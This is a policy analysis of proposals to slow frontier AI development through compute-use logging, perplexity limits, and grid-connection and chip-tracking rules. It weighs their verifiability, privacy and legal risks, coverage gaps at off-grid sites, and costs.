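In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began proposing to slow their own development, which is often called pacing. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that safety work needed time to catch up. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, rejects a complete pause but proposes a law that would, among other things, limit how fast AI systems can be used to build better ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier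 model for research into more capable ones, and that it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes his idea that labs would adopt common limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

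The most detailed plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log every job it runs, publish an audited breakdown of its compute use about every two weeks, and shift compute away from work on making models more capable. In the version on the group's blog, Larsen and Dean estimate that capping that work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year.

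| Proposal | What an auditor would have to establish | What a minimal compute-use log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a pretraining run | That no such run took place | Whether any job was big enough |
| Wait before using a new model for research | Which model the researchers were using | Nothing, because entries do not name the model |
| Cap research on capabilities | The purpose of each job | Total use, but not its purpose |
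| Stop at a level of perplexity | How well the model predicts text | Nothing |

The delayed run would be the easiest measure to verify from a log, but the delay may not achieve much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because research continues during the delay. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests for the law, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. To verify the waiting period, an auditor would need a log of which model handled each internal request.

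Developers' growing reliance on reinforcement learning makes verification harder. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the model to favor whatever scored well. Producing the attempts is inference, and Dean and Larsen count it that way. Chips doing this work could look much like chips answering customers' questions, so a classifier that separates training from inference might miss a large part of a model's training.

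Researchers have also proposed verifying a training pause by allowing only inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes checking that monitored chips run only permitted models, for instance by repeating a sample of their calculations. Such checks might catch reinforcement learning, because it keeps changing the model, but they are not ready to deploy and require far more than a list of accounts and accelerator-hours. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. If they were shut down, the electricity meter would be better evidence of it than the log.

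Perplexity has a similar limitation, since it measures a model before reinforcement learning begins. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that among open models with the same perplexity, capabilities still rose about 52% as fast as at the open frontier. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

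Research compute may be a better thing to limit, even though the size of a single training run has become a poor guide to capability. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how quickly AI software improves:

**Rate of progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45**

Dean and Larsen's illustrative company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. If a cap cut that to 15% and the company's labor stayed the same, the formula implies that progress would fall to about 52% of its former rate. Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit their error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the true share might be as high as 21%, and progress would fall only to about 61% of its former rate, which is still a considerable slowdown.

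An outside log would help with only part of such an audit. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the work into checking that the compute auditors can see is used as claimed and checking that no other compute exists. Only the AI company's own records can show what each job was for. A cloud provider's log could help with the search for hidden compute, because the provider's total for a company should match the total the company declares. A company that owns its sites would have no second log to compare with its own.

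### What the logs would expose

AI developers guard even single figures about training. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's numbers hurt the company competitively. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's perplexity figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Both companies chose what to publish, whereas a compute-use log would contain the size and dates of every job, including those still running. A rival who obtained it could see when a new model was coming and whether its training had stalled. The log could also expose the plans of companies outside AI. If a German carmaker suddenly doubled its crash simulations, a competitor might guess that a new car was on the way.

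Most customers in a minimal log would be companies, which have weaker claims to privacy than people do. But entries for a self-employed researcher would show when she worked and on what scale, and a log that extended to API accounts could show how heavily a named person used a chatbot. The database in Dean and Larsen's scheme would also include transcripts of customers' exchanges with models, except where the company had agreed not to retain them.

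The log would also attract thieves. In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that hackers linked to China had broken into several American telecom companies, stolen customers' call records, and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use the log to find out where developers were training their most valuable models, and on which machines.

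Governments also tend to find new uses for records that already exist. A 2015 Australian law required telecom companies to keep data about calls and internet connections for two years, and named a limited set of agencies that could obtain it. Other bodies, including local councils, kept getting telecom records under a different law. A tax authority might want compute-use logs to estimate a company's income, and a litigant might want them to show that a rival had trained on stolen data. Some of these uses would be worthwhile, but the companies that accepted logging in return for a grid connection would not have agreed to them.

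### Limiting the damage

The simplest protection is to leave the records with the company that made them. A regulator would then hold no central database to steal, and the daily hashes described earlier would let an outsider detect later changes to the records. Heim and colleagues think providers should often keep records internally and release them only when existing law requires it, reserving routine reports for cases such as very large training runs. But a small reseller may protect its records less well than a government agency would.

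Regulators could also collect totals instead of individual log entries. AI companies already produce such figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers compute allocation as a public measure of progress. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute during one week in July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Its IPO filing showed that most of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

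A published site total hides each tenant's use only if the site has enough tenants. At the hypothetical 100 MW site, the bank could subtract its own use from the total and learn exactly how much the cloud provider had used. To prevent this, the regulator would have to combine totals from several sites or publish nothing for sites with few tenants.

Deleting records quickly would reduce all these risks, but investigators could no longer trace a model that caused harm long after its training. A better compromise would be to delete small customers' entries after a few months and keep the largest customers' entries for several years. That would protect most people, but the software firm would also disappear from the record.

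### Keeping records and handing them over

American law treats a duty to keep records differently from a duty to give them to the government. The main precedent is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to identify their customers and keep copies of checks, and a group of banks and customers argued that this violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The Supreme Court held that making a bank keep records was not a search, because the government still needed a subpoena or other legal process to see them.

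The Court also upheld a duty on banks to report large domestic cash transactions. But two justices in the majority warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, since financial records can reveal a person's activities and beliefs. By analogy, a law that only required cloud providers to keep compute-use logs, or to report very large jobs, would probably survive a Fourth Amendment challenge. Continuous reporting on every customer would be much riskier.

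In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a Los Angeles rule that required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court ruled against the city because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. Los Angeles also required hotels to record guests' details and keep the records for 90 days. The owners had not challenged that duty, and the Court left it in place.

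A compute-logging rule would therefore need to let providers object before handing anything over. The Court allows surprise inspections more freely in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun sales, but it refused to add hotels to the list. A government might argue that data centers belong on it because they affect the grid. That argument would be more convincing for control-system access logs than for customer records. A developer might also waive its right to object in return for a faster connection, but courts limit which rights a government may require someone to give up in exchange for a benefit.

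Customers have further protection under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It applies to companies that offer the public data storage or processing over a network. That probably includes the cloud provider and the reseller, but not a site operator that only leases space. These companies may not volunteer customers' records to the government, except in cases such as an emergency or with the customer's consent. The Act sets different requirements for compelling them:

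| Record | What the government generally needs |
|---|---|
| Name, address, means of payment, and the times and lengths of sessions | A subpoena |
| Other records about the customer, probably including which accelerators it used | A court order based on specific facts showing relevance to a criminal investigation |
| The contents of files and messages | A warrant |

A regulator could not avoid these requirements just by requiring a monthly report of named customers in a grid tariff. Congress could create an exception, or providers could require customers to consent at sign-up, though customers might dispute how freely they had agreed. The Act lets a provider give records other than contents to a private company, so a private assessor could check a log without a court order for each customer. This is another reason to prefer a private assessor to a security agency. If the assessor then passed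 the names to the government, customers could reasonably complain that the government was using the assessor to evade the law.

### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

A lawsuit over electricity data suggests how data centers might fight a logging rule. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, began an emergency survey of the power used by cryptocurrency miners, which run buildings full of computers to earn digital currency. The survey covered 82 companies, according to *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024).

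The mining company Riot Platforms and a trade group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued on February 22. In their complaint, they called the survey "invasive government data collection," according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024). They argued that the survey would force them to reveal proprietary information that the EIA had no authority to collect, according to Earthjustice. They also relied on the Paperwork Reduction Act, according to crypto.news' *US EIA to scrap Bitcoin mining survey data*. That law normally requires a federal agency to invite public comment before it collects information, and the EIA had used an emergency procedure to start sooner.

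The next day, a federal court in Waco temporarily blocked the survey. On March 1 the two sides submitted a settlement ending the survey, according to Orrick's *Department of Energy discontinues crypto mining survey following a settlement agreement* (2024). Utility Dive (2024) reported that the EIA agreed to destroy the data it had received and start again with a 60-day comment period.

The miners won in eight days, but no court finally ruled on whether the EIA could ask its questions. The case therefore shows the risk of acting in haste more than it limits what the government may collect. The Paperwork Reduction Act also covers federal rules that only require companies to keep records, so a federal logging rule would have to go through the same process even if companies never had to hand over their logs.

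The EIA has been more careful with data centers, allowing the 60 days of public comment that the miners did not get. On November 27, 2026, it proposed an annual survey of sites of 1 MW or more, with comments due by January 26, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). About 1,400 respondents would have to file. The survey, Form EIA-872, would start in 2027 and cover energy use and operating characteristics, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The same report says that Congress passed a bill on December 1 telling the EIA to include computing sites in another of its regular forms, and that FERC has approved PJM's registry of large loads.

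A 1 MW site could hold only 500 accelerators at 2 kW each, so the EIA's survey would cover far smaller sites than NERC's draft standards would. It would still cover only buildings and their electricity use. The EIA could easily add a question about who rents the machines, but the miners' objection that the agency lacked authority would be much stronger against a demand for customers' names.

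## What would a grid condition miss, and what are the alternatives?

A condition on new grid connections would miss data centers that generate their own power, sites that are already connected, small sites and sites abroad. Missing the off-grid sites would leave a large gap in compute-use logs, because a developer can train a dangerous model as well on power from a gas turbine as on power from a utility. It would hardly matter for control-system access logs, since a site with no connection cannot disturb the grid.

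### Sites that make their own power

Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* counts 59 US data centers that plan to generate about 90 GW behind the meter, meaning on the customer's side of the utility's meter. According to Cleanview, the company that produced the count, that is more than a quarter of all the data center capacity planned in the country. Only about 2 GW was operating by mid-2026, and 60% existed only as announcements or early plans. Thomas expects 5 to 13 GW to be operating by the end of 2027, depending mostly on permits and construction.

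Other estimates are similar. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) put planned on-site gas generation at about 114 GW worldwide, with almost 90% of the projects in the United States. Goldman Sachs estimated that on-site plants could meet a quarter to a third of the growth in data centers' electricity demand through 2030, according to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026). An earlier edition of the same count, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, listed 56 GW, or roughly 30% of planned capacity. Developers' plans for on-site power have since grown by about 60%, but the rest of their planned capacity has grown even faster.

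The 2 GW now operating is a small amount of power, but one AI developer, xAI, uses about three-quarters of it at its Colossus sites in and near Memphis. At the 1.4 kW per chip assumed earlier, xAI's 1,498 MW of turbines there could power enough H100s to perform 10^26 operations in less than three days. AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have leased over 10 GW of capacity with on-site power. Thomas suggests that one reason on-site power suits AI developers is that a training run can resume from a saved copy after a power failure, whereas a failure at a site that serves customers cuts them off. A grid condition would therefore be especially likely to miss the sites where developers train the most powerful models.

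Some of these sites will join the grid eventually. A 366 MW gas plant at Meta's data center in El Paso will run off-grid for its first five years, after which the local utility will probably seek to connect it. A logging requirement that began at connection would miss those five years of computing. Two of the largest projects, in Utah and West Virginia, are planned without a utility connection.

Developers could also combine grid power with on-site generation. If a 50 MW threshold counted only power drawn from the grid, a site could avoid the rule by taking 49 MW from the utility and generating another gigawatt itself. The regulator could prevent this by counting the site's total load, but the rule still wouldn't cover sites that don't seek a grid connection.

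### Existing, small and foreign sites

A rule that applied only to new connections would exempt every data center already connected to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, an average of about 20 GW. Owners of exempt sites could also add computing power without applying for more electricity. Based on the server ratings given earlier, replacing H100 chips with B200s would give a site about 60% more computing power from the same amount of electricity.

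The share of AI capacity at small sites is uncertain, but even a site just under NERC's proposed 50 MW threshold could train a strong model, as the earlier comparison with DeepSeek showed. A developer that wanted more compute could build several such sites in different places. Coordinating them would slow training, so few developers would do this only to avoid keeping records, but a developer with something to hide might.

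Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had counted was in the United States and about 15% was in China. Its list covered only a fraction of the world's total. If three-quarters of new AI capacity were in the United States, and three-quarters of that used the grid, a universal condition would eventually cover about 56% of new capacity worldwide, minus any capacity at small sites. An optional condition, accepted in exchange for a faster connection, would cover less.

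### What would logging cost?

Almost all the information in a compute-use log already exists, so the main costs are staff, audits and identity checks. The table estimates the costs for the hypothetical 100 MW site. The identity-check price and storage cost come from figures given earlier, and the other amounts are assumptions.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logging software | One-off | $3 million |
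| Meters for cooling, generators and tenants | One-off | $2 million |
| Staff | Six people at $300,000 each | $1.8 million a year |
| Outside assessor | One audit a year | $1 million a year |
| Identity checks | 200 large customers a year at $4,500 each | $0.9 million a year |
| Storage | Readings every second from 45,000 accelerators | $27,000 a year |

Over a 12-year connection contract, this comes to about $50 million, or roughly one cent for each accelerator-hour the cloud provider could sell at $2. Even if the cost were three times as high, customers would barely notice it. The burden would be heavier for a small site, because the staff and the audit cost about the same at any size. At a 5 MW site, those two items alone would take about 5% of revenue, which is a good reason for a size threshold.

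Connecting earlier is worth far more. Thomas puts an AI data center's revenue at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year. Microsoft's deal with Nebius, a company that rents out accelerators, supports that range. It is worth $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW, or $11.6 million per megawatt a year. At $11 million, the hypothetical site would earn $1.1 billion a year, or about $21 million a week, so twelve years of logging would cost about two and a half weeks' revenue. Even if only a tenth of the revenue were profit, connecting six months sooner would be worth slightly more than the logging cost.

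Delay could be much more expensive than the logging itself. Suppose an assessor had to approve the logging plan of each of the 225 projects that applied to ERCOT in 2025, and each review took one team four weeks. Five teams would need about three and a half years to review them all, and 20 teams would need 45 weeks. A site that had its building and chips ready and was waiting only for approval would lose about $92 million in revenue each month, nearly twice the cost of 12 years of logging. Reviewing plans during construction would avoid most of this loss if there were enough assessors.

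### Would the rule push more sites off the grid?

Logging costs alone probably would not push developers off the grid. Crusoe, which is building data centers for OpenAI, ordered turbines with a total capacity of 1.21 GW for $1.25 billion, or about $1 million per megawatt. At that price, turbines for a 100 MW site would cost about $100 million, twice the cost of logging, before counting fuel, batteries and spare generators. The Institute for Progress adds that an off-grid developer must pay for backup capacity and a private power network that a grid customer would not need.

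But a five-week delay would cost a finished site about as much as the turbines, and developers already go off-grid mainly to avoid waiting. They also change their plans to avoid regulators. Thomas reports that some developers in Wyoming chose existing industrial parks to escape an 18-month state review. He also suggests that Texas's SB 6 may have encouraged on-site generation by letting ERCOT disconnect large sites when the grid is under stress. The evidence is only suggestive, since the Texas queue was growing rapidly at the same time.

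Developers with secretive customers are the most likely to leave the grid because of what the records would reveal. Generating power on-site would cost them more, but it would remove both the logging duty and the utility's meter, which is the auditor's best independent check. The condition could therefore fail to cover the sites officials most want to see, even if complying cost everyone else little.

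The Institute for Progress warns that slow connections could drive data centers out of the country. But moving abroad is a less attractive way to avoid a grid condition than it was a year ago, because a data center there would now be subject to the November export rule, which requires checks on who owns its customers.

### Checking where chips are

Congress is close to adding another rule for chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether someone has diverted an exported AI chip to a forbidden country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to the think tank American Compass. In July it was expected to join the Senate's annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales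 to China* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3. On December 8, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the defense bill's text included new chip-tracking requirements and that the House could vote within days.

The most technical method is to send the chip a signal and time its reply. A server at a known place sends a request, and the chip answers with a message signed by a secret key. Because signals have a maximum speed, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

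**Maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2**

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 100 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer unless the secret key has leaked.

At best, the method is accurate to about 20 miles, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip in Malaysia has not gone to China, but it might not distinguish a data center in southern Malaysia from one in Singapore, and it would not identify the building or the customer. The Shanghai company that arranged to use Blackwell chips in Jakarta would have passed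 a location check, because the chips were where they were supposed to be.

The industry has disagreed about whether such tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this. On November 30, however, it said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, but it gave no starting date (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

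*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Under such a system, smuggled chips would be unlikely to report their new location, but a buyer whose chips all stopped reporting would owe an explanation.

The Act may not lead to timed signals. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also have accepted periodic inspections, or certification by an American company that it still controlled its chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post about the version that the committee passed in March, Rehman (2026) makes the fair criticism that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a company could prepare for them. The committee's version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

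The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a new way into the chips. This risk applies to software that answers outside requests, but not to inspectors counting chips.

### Other ways to get the information

A rule requiring cloud providers to verify their customers' identities would apply to the companies that hold the customer records, regardless of a site's age, size or grid connection. The Commerce Department has proposed such a rule for foreign customers, but the proposal has stalled. Such a rule would still not cover a company that trains models on its own chips, as xAI does at Colossus. A grid condition would also miss that company if it stayed off the grid, so only a reporting duty on AI developers would reliably cover it.

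Export-license conditions already require some exporters and data centers to find out who will use the chips, and the defense bill would broaden those conditions. Chris McGuire, who served on President Biden's National Security Council, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would make Commerce require licenses for remote access to AI chips. If Commerce applied that requirement to chips in the United States, American cloud providers would have to identify their foreign customers even without the stalled identity rule.

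The federal government can also set terms as a landlord or a buyer. President Biden's January 2025 order on leasing federal land for AI data centers would have required developers to help evaluate the security implications of the models they built there. President Trump revoked the order that July but continued to offer federal land, and the Department of Energy chose four sites. A lease could require compute-use logs for its full term. Because developers could decline the terms and build elsewhere, the requirement would have a strong legal basis but would cover few data centers.

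Making logging a condition of government contracts would have wider coverage, since the largest American cloud providers all sell to the government. An agency can easily require logs of its own use, but requiring logs of every other customer's use is legally riskier. Several courts blocked a 2021 rule requiring federal contractors' staff to be vaccinated, finding that the law on government purchasing did not authorize it. A company could make a similar argument against having to keep records of customers unrelated to the contract.

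Permits are worth considering mainly because off-grid sites need them too. Nebius has had trouble getting an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant in New Jersey, which shows that an environmental agency can delay a project that needs no utility. But the agency's job is to control pollution, so it would find it as hard as FERC would to justify asking for a list of customers.

| Lever | Coverage | Who it identifies | Speed | Enforcement | Legal footing |
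|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid condition | New large US connections | Tenants and customers, if each company in the chain keeps records | Slow, since Congress would probably have to act | Strong before connection, weaker afterwards | Weak under current federal law |
| Cloud identity rule | Customers of American providers, but not companies using their own chips | Account holders and their owners | Faster for foreign customers, because a proposal exists | Fines, and providers can cut customers off | Good for foreign customers, but Americans would need a new law |
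| Export-license conditions | Mainly chips abroad | Customers and their ultimate parents | Already in force for some sites | Loss of access to new chips | Strong |
| Chip location verification | Exported chips | Nobody, since it shows only where a chip is | Up to a year after enactment, under the committee's version | Investigation of missing chips and penalties for exporters | Clear if the defense bill passes |
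| Federal leases, permits and purchasing | Federal sites, permit applicants and government suppliers | Whoever the terms specify | Fast for new leases and contracts | Loss of the lease, permit or contract | Strong for leases, weaker for permits and for terms unrelated to a purchase |

### Which combinations would help?

The most useful combination is a cloud identity rule with energy data from the grid. At the hypothetical site, the cloud provider's log would name the reseller, and the utility would tell an assessor how much electricity the provider's halls had used. The energy data would make it hard for the provider to leave a large customer out of its log. For the assessor to compare the log with the energy data, each log entry would need to identify the site the same way the grid operator's register does.

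This arrangement would require little from grid regulators. PJM's registry of large loads would supply the list of sites in its territory, and the utility already has the readings. The utility would still need a duty to give them to an assessor, which legislators could include in the cloud rule. Unlike a connection condition, that duty could apply to every existing customer.

For off-grid sites, a government would need a substitute for both the register and the meter. Thomas found many of these sites through air permits, which often list the turbines, and used satellite images to check what developers had built. A government could do the same. Ohio has made such sites harder to find with a 45-day approval process for on-site power plants without public notice. A government could also measure the gas a site buys, though this would be less accurate than an electricity reading because generators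 differ in efficiency.

Location verification and export-license conditions complement each other well abroad. Location verification could show that a Malaysian data center still had the chips it bought, and a license condition could require the operator to report who was using them. Location verification would add much less to a grid condition in the United States, because the Chip Security Act covers exported chips and the utility already knows where its customers are.

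### The case for leaving grid regulators out

Grid regulators already have more to do than they can manage, and connecting data centers faster is their most urgent task. They know little about cloud computing and have weak legal authority over it. Kahrl and Frick reviewed 41 ways to speed up connections and concluded that the hardest were those where federal and state authority overlapped. Requiring customer records would add another dispute over that overlap. A company's lawsuit over the logs might also delay the rest of the tariff, including faster connection for sites that can cut their demand and the accompanying security rules for control systems.

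If logging pushed sites off the grid, the public would also lose those sites' contributions to the fixed cost of power lines, and their computing would still go unrecorded. The Institute for Progress notes that a large customer can help lower other customers' bills by sharing that fixed cost, as long as it pays for the extra costs it causes.

Supporters of a grid condition can reply that a cloud rule on its own would depend too heavily on providers' honesty. A utility has no stake in which customers a provider reports, and its meter is hard to tamper with. The connection process also alerts officials to new sites years before they open, so an assessor has time to insist on separate meters while the building is still being designed. Fitting those meters later could require shutting down circuits that customers are using.

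The reply is convincing about meters and registration, but it does not justify making compute-use logs a condition of connection. A grid regulator could require the meters and leave the customer records to whoever regulates cloud providers. The meters would also be useful to the grid regulator itself, because separate readings for chips, cooling and generators would help it predict how a site will behave when a power line fails.
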